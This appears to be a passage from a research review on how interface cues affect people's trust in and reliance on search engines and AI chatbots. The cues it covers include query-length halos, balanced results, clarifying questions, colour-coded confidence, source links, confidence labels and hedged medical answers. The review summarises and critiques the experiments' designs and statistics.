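Agapie, Golovchinsky and Qvarfordt (2012), in *Encouraging Behavior*, tested a much simpler form of feedback. They surrounded a search box with a pink glow that shrank and turned blue as the user typed more words, hoping that people would write longer queries to reach the more pleasant colour. Mechanical Turk workers used the box to solve three search puzzles, and some also read that the system performed better with longer queries.

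Queries averaged 4.2 words with neither the halo nor the instruction, 6.6 with the halo alone, 5.3 with the instruction alone, and 4.5 with both. The researchers could not explain why using both led to shorter queries than using either alone. The results are less certain than they would appear from the small p-values, because 39 of the 100 people who started dropped out and the analysis treated 451 queries from 61 people as independent.

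*Exploring the Query Halo Effect in Site Search* (Hiemstra, Hauff and Azzopardi, 2017) describes a second experiment that Agapie's team published in 2013. In that experiment, the halo again lengthened queries, but a version running from blue to pink did not. Hiemstra and colleagues tested the halo on a Dutch university's live search engine for 50 days, with 3,506 users. Queries averaged 2.16 terms with the halo and 2.18 without it. A version that changed colour with every character also had no effect.

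Users of the live site mostly had simple needs, such as finding the library page, while the original puzzles required several steps. Longer queries also did not lead to clicks on higher-ranked results, so users had no reason to type more. The halo rewarded longer queries whether or not they helped, and a coloured display in a chatbot could reward long prompts in the same way.

### Narrow queries and broader results

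A query can also be too one-sided. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) report 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They call "caffeine health risks" a narrow query because it presumes one side of the question. People's existing beliefs weakly predicted the direction of their queries, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24 on six assigned topics. When the researchers assigned narrow queries at random, people's beliefs afterwards leaned in the direction of their query. Few participants said they were trying to confirm what they already thought.

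In a study of 130 people, asking half of them to run a second search of their own moved their beliefs no further from their original ones than a single search did. Asking people to think about the opposite query worked better. Among 431 people assigned to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, the two groups' beliefs normally ended up 1.67 points apart on a seven-point scale. The gap was 0.87 when people considered beforehand how the opposite search might have changed their view.

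Leung and Urminsky had more success when they changed what the system returned. In one study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental ability. Half received the most relevant answer and half received a balanced one, and neither group knew there were two versions. The balanced answers shifted average beliefs from 3.40 to 3.98, and people found them just as useful and relevant.

Broadening results in this way compensates for the user's habit without changing it. These studies measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. Leung, quoted in Biz New Orleans' *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias*, says researchers still need to establish when broader results would expose people to more inaccurate content. For a question with a clear answer, such as whether traction helps back pain, a balanced reply could give the wrong side more space than it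 deserves.

### Clarifying questions

An assistant can also ask the user for missing details before it answers. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people making everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing a recommendation. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, for instance by offering two-week delivery for a lock needed within one week. The researchers wrote the opening requests, so the experiment shows only how clarifying questions changed what people asked afterwards.

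People who had answered the questions asked for changes to 40% of recommendations, compared with 54% in the other group. Some of that drop is a benefit, because requests based on personal preference fell from 19% to 11%. But people also spent less time reading, about 55 seconds instead of 81, and the share of recommendations they accepted unchanged rose from 61% to 76% for correct ones and from 39% to 52% for faulty ones. The gap between the two rates hardly changed, so answering the questions made people more accepting without making them much better at spotting errors.

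People missed errors more often in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with an error there and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people regarded those parts as settled. The researchers could not separate this from the effect of personalisation, because the same parts matched what the user had just chosen.

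### Which feedback worked

The clearest changes in searching came from help tied to something the user had just done: the sidebar tips, the checks on draft questions and the better example queries. General coaching left people reading less, and the halo's effect disappeared in ordinary use. There is less evidence that any of this help improved people's answers. The example queries led people to more relevant documents and the checks on questions helped students remember more, but neither experiment tested whether people believed the right answer afterwards. Bink's two experiments tested this, and neither the coach nor the tips produced a significant improvement.

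## Colour-coded confidence in a product search tool

A search tool can also prompt people to search again by marking a doubtful figure in its answer. Spatharioti and colleagues tested this at Microsoft Research in two experiments. The first measured how often people accepted an unmarked wrong figure, and the second added colour-coded confidence. Colour roughly doubled the share of people who made the right choice on a question the tool tended to get wrong, but the experiment's design favoured the display in ways a real product might not.

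### Choosing a delivery vehicle

Participants played the owner of an urban delivery service choosing between two SUVs. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space relative to its length (with the rear seats folded down). Each choice therefore had a correct answer that depended on four measurements.

In the first experiment, in spring 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 90 Mechanical Turk workers to an ordinary search engine built on Bing or a tool built on GPT-3.5. The tool answered in prose, gave no links and could not refer back to earlier questions. Everyone made five choices, the first four involving popular vehicles on which the tool was usually right. The fifth always included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The tool tended to give its cargo space with the seats up, which made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one.

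| | Ordinary search | Language-model tool |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per choice | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Query complexity (up to 5) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Correct on the first four choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the 4Runner choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the search experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The researchers scored queries by content rather than word count, giving a point for each vehicle named, each measurement mentioned and any request to calculate the ratio. Queries with this much detail are rare in ordinary search. In Bing's 2022 logs for popular SUVs, 63% of queries named one vehicle and no measurement, and fewer than one in 200 named two vehicles. People using the language-model tool started with more detailed queries than the search group and added more detail over the five choices. A brief tutorial and the wording of the task encouraged this, but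 it shows that people can abandon the habit of searching by keyword within minutes.

The new habit hurt accuracy on the 4Runner question. Of the 51 people using the tool, 30 asked only one question. Twenty-three of them received a wrong answer and chose the wrong vehicle; most had pasted in the question from the instructions. The other seven, who tended to reword it, received a right answer and chose correctly. All 11 people who sent four or more queries received accurate answers and chose correctly. Asking for one fact at a time was slower but avoided the error.

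Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again. In an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) describe the figure as abnormally small for a large SUV. The two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, which suggests that people misled by the tool did not know it.

The comparison with ordinary search is less reliable than it appears in the table. Judging by the reported statistics, the analysis included 80 people, only 29 of them in the search group. If impatient people were more likely to abandon the slower search engine, those who stayed may have been unusually careful. Even so, a gap of 46 percentage points is too large to dismiss.

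### Adding colour to the figures

The second experiment had 120 participants and three choices. Everyone used the same language-model tool instead of an ordinary search engine. A third of participants saw plain text, a third saw low-confidence measurements in red, and a third saw low-confidence measurements in red and high-confidence ones in green.

The colours came from token probabilities. The tool showed a number in red if the model had assigned it a probability of 50% or less. For 47.2 cubic feet, the tool used only the probability of "47". OpenAI did not provide these probabilities for GPT-3.5, so the researchers had to use the older GPT-3.

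A token probability can be related to the probability that a car has a certain cargo space, but the two are not the same. If a model has learned a vehicle's cargo volume both with the seats up and with the seats down, it may divide its probability between the two numbers, and whichever one it prints could then appear in red.

The researchers also influenced when the tool would be right or wrong. They put the correct measurements in the model's hidden instructions for every query except the first one in the third choice, which again involved the 4Runner. The tool therefore gave mostly accurate, high-confidence figures for the first two choices. Its first answer in the third choice often contained a wrong figure with low confidence, which a second query would usually correct.

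| | No colour | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the third choice | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Average queries, first two choices | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Average queries, third choice | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Rated reliability (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Rated search experience (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Both coloured versions did significantly better than plain text on the third choice. The two coloured versions differed by five percentage points, or about two people in groups of about 40, so there is no good evidence that adding green helped.

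The improvement came from follow-up queries. Nineteen people in the plain-text group began both the second and third choices by asking for the whole comparison. Only two of them sent a meaningful follow-up, although all 19 had the right answer on the second choice and the wrong one on the third. Among people with coloured figures who began the same way, 5 of 24 followed up on the second choice and 15 of 31 on the third. On the third choice, 48% followed up with colour and 11% without (p is about 0.007 in a simple test).

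People with coloured figures checked more when the answer was wrong than when it was right, as appropriate reliance requires, so colour did more than make them generally suspicious. But about half of those who began with the full comparison did not follow up, and more than 40% of people with coloured figures still chose the wrong vehicle.

The extra checking took time, and it may have made the tool less pleasant to use. Neither drop in the experience rating was statistically significant (p = 0.19 for red only and 0.06 for both colours), but the groups were too small to rule out a real drop of half a point. People with coloured figures were also more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources. Other evidence on whether people like such colours is mixed. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do and Weisz, 2024), the 104 participants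 preferred a design that coloured phrases throughout the answer by how factual they were. But in a larger trust experiment, colour highlighting lowered trust at both confidence levels.

### Why people checked

The red mark showed people which number to check just as they were about to use it, and they could check it by typing another short query. The coaching chatbot gave only general advice, before people had seen any results.

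The figure also looked odd, which supported the warning. The tool showed its working, so people could compare the vehicles' measurements. Spatharioti and colleagues added this feature after noticing that it exposed inconsistencies and helped people learn the usual range of values. Almost no one checked the small number when it appeared without the colour, but many did when the colour was added. A wrong but plausible figure might have drawn fewer follow-ups, even in red.

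A similar signal was less useful when people could not ask again. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), about 100 people saw GPT-4o's advice on logic and estimation questions with its less probable words highlighted in red or pink, and about 100 saw it without highlighting. On the logic questions, people whose own answer conflicted with wrong advice kept their answer 62% of the time with highlighting and 44% without. People who saw highlighting also switched to right advice less often, 52% of the time compared with 66%, but this difference was not significant. The highlighting seems to have made people more cautious without helping them much to tell right advice from wrong. The tasks also differed from product search, so the lack of a second query may not be the only reason the signal was less useful.

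Green, unlike red, gives people a reason to stop checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on reliance, distinguishes cues that make checking easier from cues that make an answer look more authoritative. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found signs of the second effect in an experiment with 5,151 people. On average, participants rated the accuracy of answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for low confidence, and the effect did not depend on whether the answer was right. In a separate interview, one person took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer.

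### When the colour misses the error

The experiment tested the display under favourable conditions, with low confidence where the error was likely to be. Its results allow a rough estimate of what would happen with a weaker signal. Suppose that red marked nearly every error in the experiment, and that people who see an unmarked error do as badly as the plain-text group. If r is the share of errors marked red, the share of correct choices with the red-only display is about

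0.26 + 0.27r.

That gives 53% when red marks every error, about 40% when it marks half and 26% when it marks none. The two-colour display could do worse than this, because it would show the missed errors in green.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) documented such misses, showing that language models can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) examines cases in which a model answers a direct question correctly but gets it wrong when the same question appears in a different prompt. Similarly, in the first car experiment, the pasted question tended to produce the error and reworded versions tended not to. A user would have to reword the question to avoid the error, but has no reason to do so when the model appears confident.

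People also often fail to notice when a confidence display is misleading. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of people using an overconfident system recognised that it was overconfident. People using that system followed 41% of its wrong suggestions, compared with 28% for people using a well-calibrated one.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of highlight placement. The researchers gave 30 programmers faulty code written by OpenAI's Codex model. One version highlighted the tokens with the lowest probabilities, and another highlighted the tokens that other programmers had most often changed when correcting the same code. Both highlighted about 200 characters across three tasks.

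In one task, the only error in the code was an extra "0". The probability highlights fell on correct words such as "class" and "return", while the highlights based on earlier corrections marked only the zero. Across all the tasks, programmers changed 65% of the tokens marked by the correction-based highlights and 26% of those marked by the probability highlights. With the correction-based highlights, they finished in 8.6 minutes instead of 9.6, and their code passed 50% of the tests, compared with 30% with the probability highlights and 38% with no highlights. The differences in accuracy were not significant.

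The better highlights drew on corrections people had already made to the same code, which an ordinary product would not have. They show how much well-placed highlights can help, but not how to place them in a new answer. A product could generate the probability highlights, but these gave no benefit over plain code.

The car experiment also made checking likely to succeed, because the hidden instructions contained the correct measurements and a second query usually returned the right figure. An ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake, and a user who saw the same wrong number twice could become more confident in it. The experiment therefore shows that colour can prompt a second query, but not that asking the same model again is a reliable way to check.

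### What has changed since GPT-3

GPT-3 was already out of date when the researchers used it and is many generations behind the models of late 2026, so the accuracy results are a poor guide to how often people would choose the wrong car with a current product. The tendency to follow up on a marked figure depends more on people than on the model, so it is more likely to still hold.

Many current tools also search the web before they answer, and Warren and colleagues describe source links as common in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A buyer can now check an answer against the manufacturer's page, which is a more independent check than asking the model again. But a tool can still misrepresent the page it cites.

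Live search and reasoning also make the probabilities behind the colours less informative. A model that copies a cargo volume from a web page may assign the number a high probability whether or not the page is right. A reasoning model may settle on a figure early in its reasoning and then repeat it in the answer, so the probability of the final number would mostly measure how reliably the model copies its own text.

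*aiXamine* (2025) notes that many models' APIs restrict access to the probabilities. According to *LLM-FACETS* (2026), no standard web interface presents them visually for people without technical training.

Newer methods score whole claims instead of single tokens. In *SpanUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) use the example of a sentence saying that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. A token method gives "physicist" a moderate uncertainty score because other words could have followed "Polish". Their method, which uses the model's hidden states, rates "Polish physicist" as fairly certain and marks the wrong date. This may matter to users, since word-by-word highlighting in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) increased their agreement with the AI without improving error detection. However, Zhang and colleagues trained their method on how often repeated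 answers failed to support a claim, so, like an agreement score, it can miss an error that a model repeats every time.

Longer answers may contain many doubtful claims, and people have time to check only a few. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that ranks these claims, explains why each is doubtful and suggests what to do next. Eighteen people checked answers more efficiently with it than with plain confidence cues, and reported a lower workload.

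Better accuracy also makes a red mark harder to interpret. Suppose a tool prints 1,000 figures, 50 of them wrong, and marks 80% of the wrong figures and 10% of the right ones in red. It would mark 40 errors and 95 correct figures, so about seven in ten warnings would be false alarms. In the car experiment, people saw the red warning mainly on the last question, where it was usually justified, so they had little chance to learn to ignore it.

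## Links, confidence labels and feedback in two large trust experiments

The car experiment tested one kind of display on about 40 people per version. Two much larger experiments, with roughly 10,000 participants in total, tested links, coloured text, confidence labels, ratings from other users and a verdict on whether the answer was correct. Both measured trust but not reliance, since neither had people use an answer to make a decision.

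### The same text with different additions

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, recruited 4,927 people to represent US adults. In spring 2024, each person read answers to the same nine queries. Five were about policy debates, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime, and four were more ordinary, such as how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results.

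All participants saw the same wording for each answer. One group saw plain AI answers without links. Another saw the text laid out as an ordinary Google search snippet and were told that AI had not written it. The other four groups each saw the AI answers with one addition. This design separates the effect of presentation from that of the information, which comparisons between a chatbot and a search engine cannot do when the two return different facts.

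Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was. The trust score is the average of these ratings, with the bias rating reversed. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

| | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| **Compared with the plain AI answer** | | |
| Reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
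| Colour highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| General explanation of the system | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Ratings by other users (high and low combined) | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| **Compared within one group** | | |
| One faulty link instead of all valid links | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Orange highlighting only, instead of orange and green | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Low ratings by other users instead of high ones | −0.21 | −0.29 |

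These effects are small. Trust scores had a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 points, so links raised trust by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

The paper also reports, on weak evidence, that people trust AI search less than ordinary search. The main analysis did not account for each person giving nine ratings, so Li and Aral ran a second test. They reshuffled people between the groups 500 times to see how often chance alone would produce such a gap. The difference in trust was no longer significant (p = 0.27), although people were still less willing to share answers labelled as AI (p = 0.02). The effects of links and highlighting on trust remained significant.

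### Faulty links

For seven of the nine queries, the researchers made a second version of the linked answer in which they replaced one link with a faulty one. The faulty link was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. Each person in the links group saw the faulty version for three of the seven queries. Faulty links did not significantly change trust, whether broken or irrelevant.

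Few participants seem to have opened the links, which would explain this result, because people cannot discover that a link is faulty without opening it. The links group spent about six seconds longer on each page and averaged a third of a click more, on pages where the ratings alone took several clicks. They looked longest at the first answer, but even there a faulty link did not significantly lower their trust. Only one link per answer was faulty, so the experiment does not show that people would trust an answer whose links were all invented.

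Li and Aral left two queries out of this comparison because Google's original answers to them already contained errors. The answer on government policy to fight inflation included raising public spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. Inflation was one of the three topics on which links significantly raised trust, even though the article linked in this answer was evidence that the answer was wrong.

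### Orange and green highlighting

In the highlighting group, green meant Google Search had found content similar to the statement, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The researchers coloured the statements by hand after checking the evidence online. The colours reflected outside evidence, unlike those in the car experiment, which came from the model's token probabilities.

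The paper concludes that highlighting lowers trust whether the confidence shown is high or low. The design supports a narrower conclusion, because nobody saw green alone. Participants saw either orange alone or both colours, and trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points overall. If people saw the two versions about equally often, the effects were approximately

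orange only: −0.16 − 0.17 = −0.33

orange and green: −0.16 + 0.17 = +0.01.

By this estimate, almost all the loss of trust came from answers that showed only warnings. The green passages seem to have offset the orange ones. The lower trust may have been justified, since the researchers used orange to mark claims with conflicting evidence. The experiment cannot show whether it was, because it did not score people's judgements against the truth, and several of the policy questions have no agreed answer.

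Highlighting made people spend about five seconds less on each page, and orange alone reduced the time further. The red numbers in the car experiment led people to check more, but they had a choice to make and could send another query, while Li and Aral's participants could only rate the answer and move on.

### Ratings by other users and a general explanation

A fourth group saw a sentence giving the percentage of users who had found generative information on the topic helpful. The researchers picked the number at random, from 65 to 95 for some answers and from 5 to 35 for others. People trusted answers with low percentages less than answers with high ones, though the percentages contained no information about quality. The effects of the high and low percentages nearly cancelled out, so the table shows almost no overall effect.

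Real ratings could be more informative, but an AI system may write a new answer each time, so earlier users may not have rated the text that the next person sees. Li and Aral dealt with this by attaching the rating to the topic. Users may also fail to notice an error, like the people in Mayerhofer and colleagues' study who grew more confident in wrong answers. If such users rated a wrong answer as helpful, they would mislead the next reader.

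The general explanation described how Google's system works and its strengths and weaknesses, including the claim that using high-quality web results significantly reduces invented information. It had no effect on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. Because the explanation was the same for every answer, it could not help anyone tell good answers from bad ones.

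### What users think "confidence" means

A display that does refer to the particular answer can still fail if people misread it. Warren and colleagues, at the University of Copenhagen and Meta, began with interviews of eight AI users aged 16 to 29. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the information would mean. A label reading "85% confident" could have at least four meanings for them:

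- The answer has an 85% chance of being correct.
- 85% of the statements in the answer are correct.
- 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites.
- The system has already checked the answer.

Several people switched between meanings during a single interview. Each meaning suggests a different next step. Someone who accepts the second might look for the faulty part of the answer, while someone who accepts the third might ask whether the source is reliable. The participant who thought high confidence meant the system had "double-checked" concluded that she would not need to check for herself. In Kumaran's tests, stated confidence best tracked whether the model would go on to submit its answer, which matches none of these meanings.

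Most of the eight participants preferred percentages to words such as "high" because numbers seemed more exact. Others found a percentage vague unless the system explained how it was calculated. Participants thought low confidence beside a right answer would be confusing but acceptable, and they considered high confidence beside a wrong answer much more serious. One said it would probably make him stop using AI.

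The researchers then surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. The share who considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident ranged from 79% for health advice to 42% for role-playing and games. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked answers, while looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were the most common. About 95% said they checked answers some of the time, and only 14 people said they always did. These figures are self-reported, and records of what users open suggest that they check less than they say.

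### One answer, before and after the verdict

The experiment ran in June 2025 with 5,151 participants. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions gave a wrong answer. The wrong plant answer recommended daily watering and direct sunlight, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

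Below the answer, participants saw one of six displays:

- no indicator
- a label reading high or low confidence
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- a more prominent bubble showing high or low confidence
- icons representing sources
- source icons with confidence wording, such as a remark that experts agree or that few sources say the same

After at least 30 seconds, people rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. The next screen showed whether the answer was correct, and they rated the chatbot again.

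The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison | Rating | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the verdict** | | |
| Right answer versus wrong answer | Accuracy | 0.16 |
| Right answer versus wrong answer | Trust | 0.08 |
| Confidence label versus percentage | Trust | 0.13 |
| Source icons versus percentage | Trust | 0.16 |
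| **After the verdict** | | |
| Right answer versus wrong answer | Trust | 1.94 |
| Right answer versus wrong answer | Overall impression | 2.40 |

Before the verdict, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.08 means that a random person shown a right answer would trust the chatbot more than a random person shown a wrong one 52% of the time. After the verdict, the figure is about 91%.

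The choice of display also made little difference. Labels and source icons produced more initial trust than percentages, but no display differed significantly from showing nothing. Percentages came last even though interviewees preferred them, possibly because "85%" makes the chance of error more obvious than "high" does, and "30%" sounds worse than "low".

People who saw a confidence indicator rated right answers as 0.16 points more accurate than wrong ones, and high-confidence answers as 0.15 points more accurate than low-confidence ones. They would therefore rate a wrong answer with high confidence about as accurate as a right answer with low confidence. A confidence display that is often wrong could cancel out people's slight ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

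### Why the verdict outweighed the display

After participants learned whether the answer was right, trust no longer differed significantly between the six displays. An earlier confidence figure of 85% gives people no further information about an answer they already know is wrong. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

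The procedure made the verdict on whether the response was correct especially influential. The second set of questions reminded participants of the verdict before asking for their final impression. Each participant had seen the chatbot answer only one question, so they had no other answers to judge it by. When a chatbot shows 30% confidence and turns out to be wrong, the low score is a useful warning, but one example isn't enough to show that such warnings are reliable.

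Trust fell more on average after high confidence than after low confidence (0.57 points against 0.41). Warren and colleagues see this as a sign that people judge confident errors harshly, and suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. But part of the difference may be because high confidence had made people's first impressions more favourable, so their trust had further to fall. The larger fall does not by itself show that they ended up trusting the chatbot less.

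### Learning from repeated errors

Over repeated questions, users can learn whether a confidence display is reliable. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), which predates most current chatbots, tested this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 made-up questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they were correct.

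For the control group, the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. A second group saw the same pattern, except that answers 11 to 15 were wrong but had confidence of at least 70%. This group's average bet was 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, and 78% of its bets were correct, compared with 89%. Five right answers with very low confidence did less harm. After the unusual answers, people in the control group earned 5.2 cents per question, compared with 4.2 for those who had seen the underconfident answers and 4.0 for those who had seen the confident wrong ones.

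In a further test, one confidently wrong answer did not significantly reduce people's bets, but three did. Among people who had seen five such answers, 86% of judgements were correct up to the 40th question and 90% after it, close to the control group's 92%. They had largely relearned how to use the display, but their bets stayed low, at about 5.4 cents.

A confidence display can therefore still matter when people get correctness feedback. In the betting game, people learned from the feedback how to use the display, but the display was unusually good. Its confidence ranges for right and wrong answers hardly overlapped, giving an AUROC of about 0.96, far above the 0.51 to 0.80 that Kumaran found for non-reasoning models. With a weaker signal, people would have less to learn from the feedback.

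*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), an older study of prediction tasks, also found that people were sensitive to the AI's errors. Seeing outcomes generally raised trust and performance over time. But when people followed the AI and it did worse than they would have done, they trusted it less on the next task, and their performance fell.

Chatbots can also argue for their answers, which may make errors harder to learn from. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had psychology students discuss five science and reasoning questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. On the first four questions, it defended either the right answer every time or the wrong one every time.

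In the third experiment, the fifth question was one the student had already answered correctly, with average confidence of 95%, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Half the students had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | With correctness feedback | Without feedback |
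|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied much less on the assistant that had been wrong, but without it, the assistant's record had no significant effect on reliance. This result is a direct measure of reliance, so it is stronger evidence for the value of correctness feedback than a change in trust ratings.

Students who had learned that the assistant was right four times were more likely to follow it when it was wrong than students who had received no feedback (67% against 38%). The paper does not test this comparison, but with 39 to 61 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A good record gives users a reason to trust the next answer, but it does not help them recognise a wrong one.

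The first experiment ended with a question that students were unsure about. Of those who had seen the assistant be wrong four times in a row, 61% still accepted its answer, compared with 95% of those whose assistant had always been right. The researchers had chosen a persuasive model and told it to mislead, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary chatbots.

Jones and colleagues also point out that everyday users seldom get such clear feedback. People often ask about things they don't know, which makes errors hard for them to notice. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many other things, and some historical or political questions are never settled. A search tool could not simply mark its answers right or wrong, because a tool that could detect a wrong answer could correct it.

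### Lower trust without a clear change in reliance

PaperTrail is an experimental tool for questions about scientific papers. It splits an AI answer into separate claims, matches them to claims and evidence in the papers, and marks what is unsupported or left out. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) compared the tool with an ordinary display of source passages in a study of 26 NASA researchers, and found that trust could change without a matching change in behaviour.

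Each researcher edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, one with ordinary sources and one with PaperTrail. One draft summarised four papers, and the other defended a paper against likely criticism. Trust in the language model averaged 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary sources and 3.68 with PaperTrail (p = 0.015). The study measured reliance by how much of the draft people kept, where 1 meant they changed nothing of substance. Reliance was 0.73 with ordinary sources and 0.75 with PaperTrail, which was not a significant difference.

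Several participants blamed time pressure. They had about 20 minutes per task, and the system responded slowly. One wrote that the time limit made them depend on the AI more and check less. People also found PaperTrail harder to use. They may have recognised that the draft needed checking but lacked the time.

The study is too small to rule out a modest change in reliance. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 participants, some for rushing and others because delays had kept them from using the system properly. Participants who kept the AI's text were not necessarily overrelying on it, since some of it may have been right. The researchers did not assess whether edits removed errors, and a person who corrected one crucial number would score almost the same as someone who changed nothing.

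Jones and colleagues found a similar gap in their second experiment, which gave no feedback. Students rated the frequency of errors at 4.0 out of 7 for the assistant that was always wrong and 3.0 for the one that was always right. Yet when the two assistants argued against an answer the students were unsure about, 89% and 90% of students accepted what they said.

Li and Aral also recorded some behaviour, and found that people who trusted an answer more clicked slightly more and spent slightly less time on the page. But trust accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in either measure. Clicks and reading time also don't show what people decided, since a quick reader may be either convinced or uninterested. A display that raises trust by a tenth of a point might therefore have a large effect on what people do with an answer, or none.

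## Hedged and highlighted uncertainty in answers to medical questions

A display's effect on reliance is easier to measure when people have to make a decision. In two experiments, people read an AI answer to a difficult medical question, could check it, and then answered yes or no themselves. One experiment added hedges to the AI answers, which reduced overreliance. The other attached uncertainty scores to the whole answer, to each step of the reasoning or to each word, and none of these reduced overreliance.

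### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 Mechanical Turk workers answered eight medical questions. Three groups saw AI answers presented as coming from a fictional search tool, "AI system A", and a fourth saw none. Everyone could search the web. The answers and their links came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

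In the first group, every answer opened with a plain yes or no. In the second, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer was the same in all three groups. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was right.

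| | No hedge | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | n/a |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Willingness to use the tool (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | n/a |
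| Reported doing their own web search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |

The figures are estimates from statistical models that account for differences between people and questions. First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI's answers, confidence in them and willingness to use the tool, and significantly raised the share of correct answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions on agreement, accuracy and confidence in the AI, but these were not significant.

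People without AI answers did best. The AI tool was wrong half the time, and nearly everyone without it searched the web instead. Anything that sent people from the tool to a search engine would therefore have tended to improve their accuracy in this experiment.

Hedging did not significantly change how often people opened the tool's links. Across the groups, people clicked at least one link for 31% to 35% of answers but reported using the linked sources for 64% to 72%. One participant explained part of the difference by saying that a link's title was enough if it agreed with the answer.

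### Hedges on right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues also analysed right and wrong answers separately, though they had not planned this analysis in advance. The table shows how often people accepted each kind of answer.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Group with no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
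| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Both kinds of hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. The hedges were placed at random, so they could not show which answers were wrong, and people must have learned more after reading them. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The hedges prompted searches, which helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

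The first-person group also accepted fewer of the unhedged wrong answers, 56% compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge. Seeing hedges on some answers may have made people warier of all of them, which would fit their lower willingness to use the tool. The impersonal group showed no such effect on unhedged answers. An impersonal hedge had a larger effect on the answer it introduced, but it also led people to reject more right answers.

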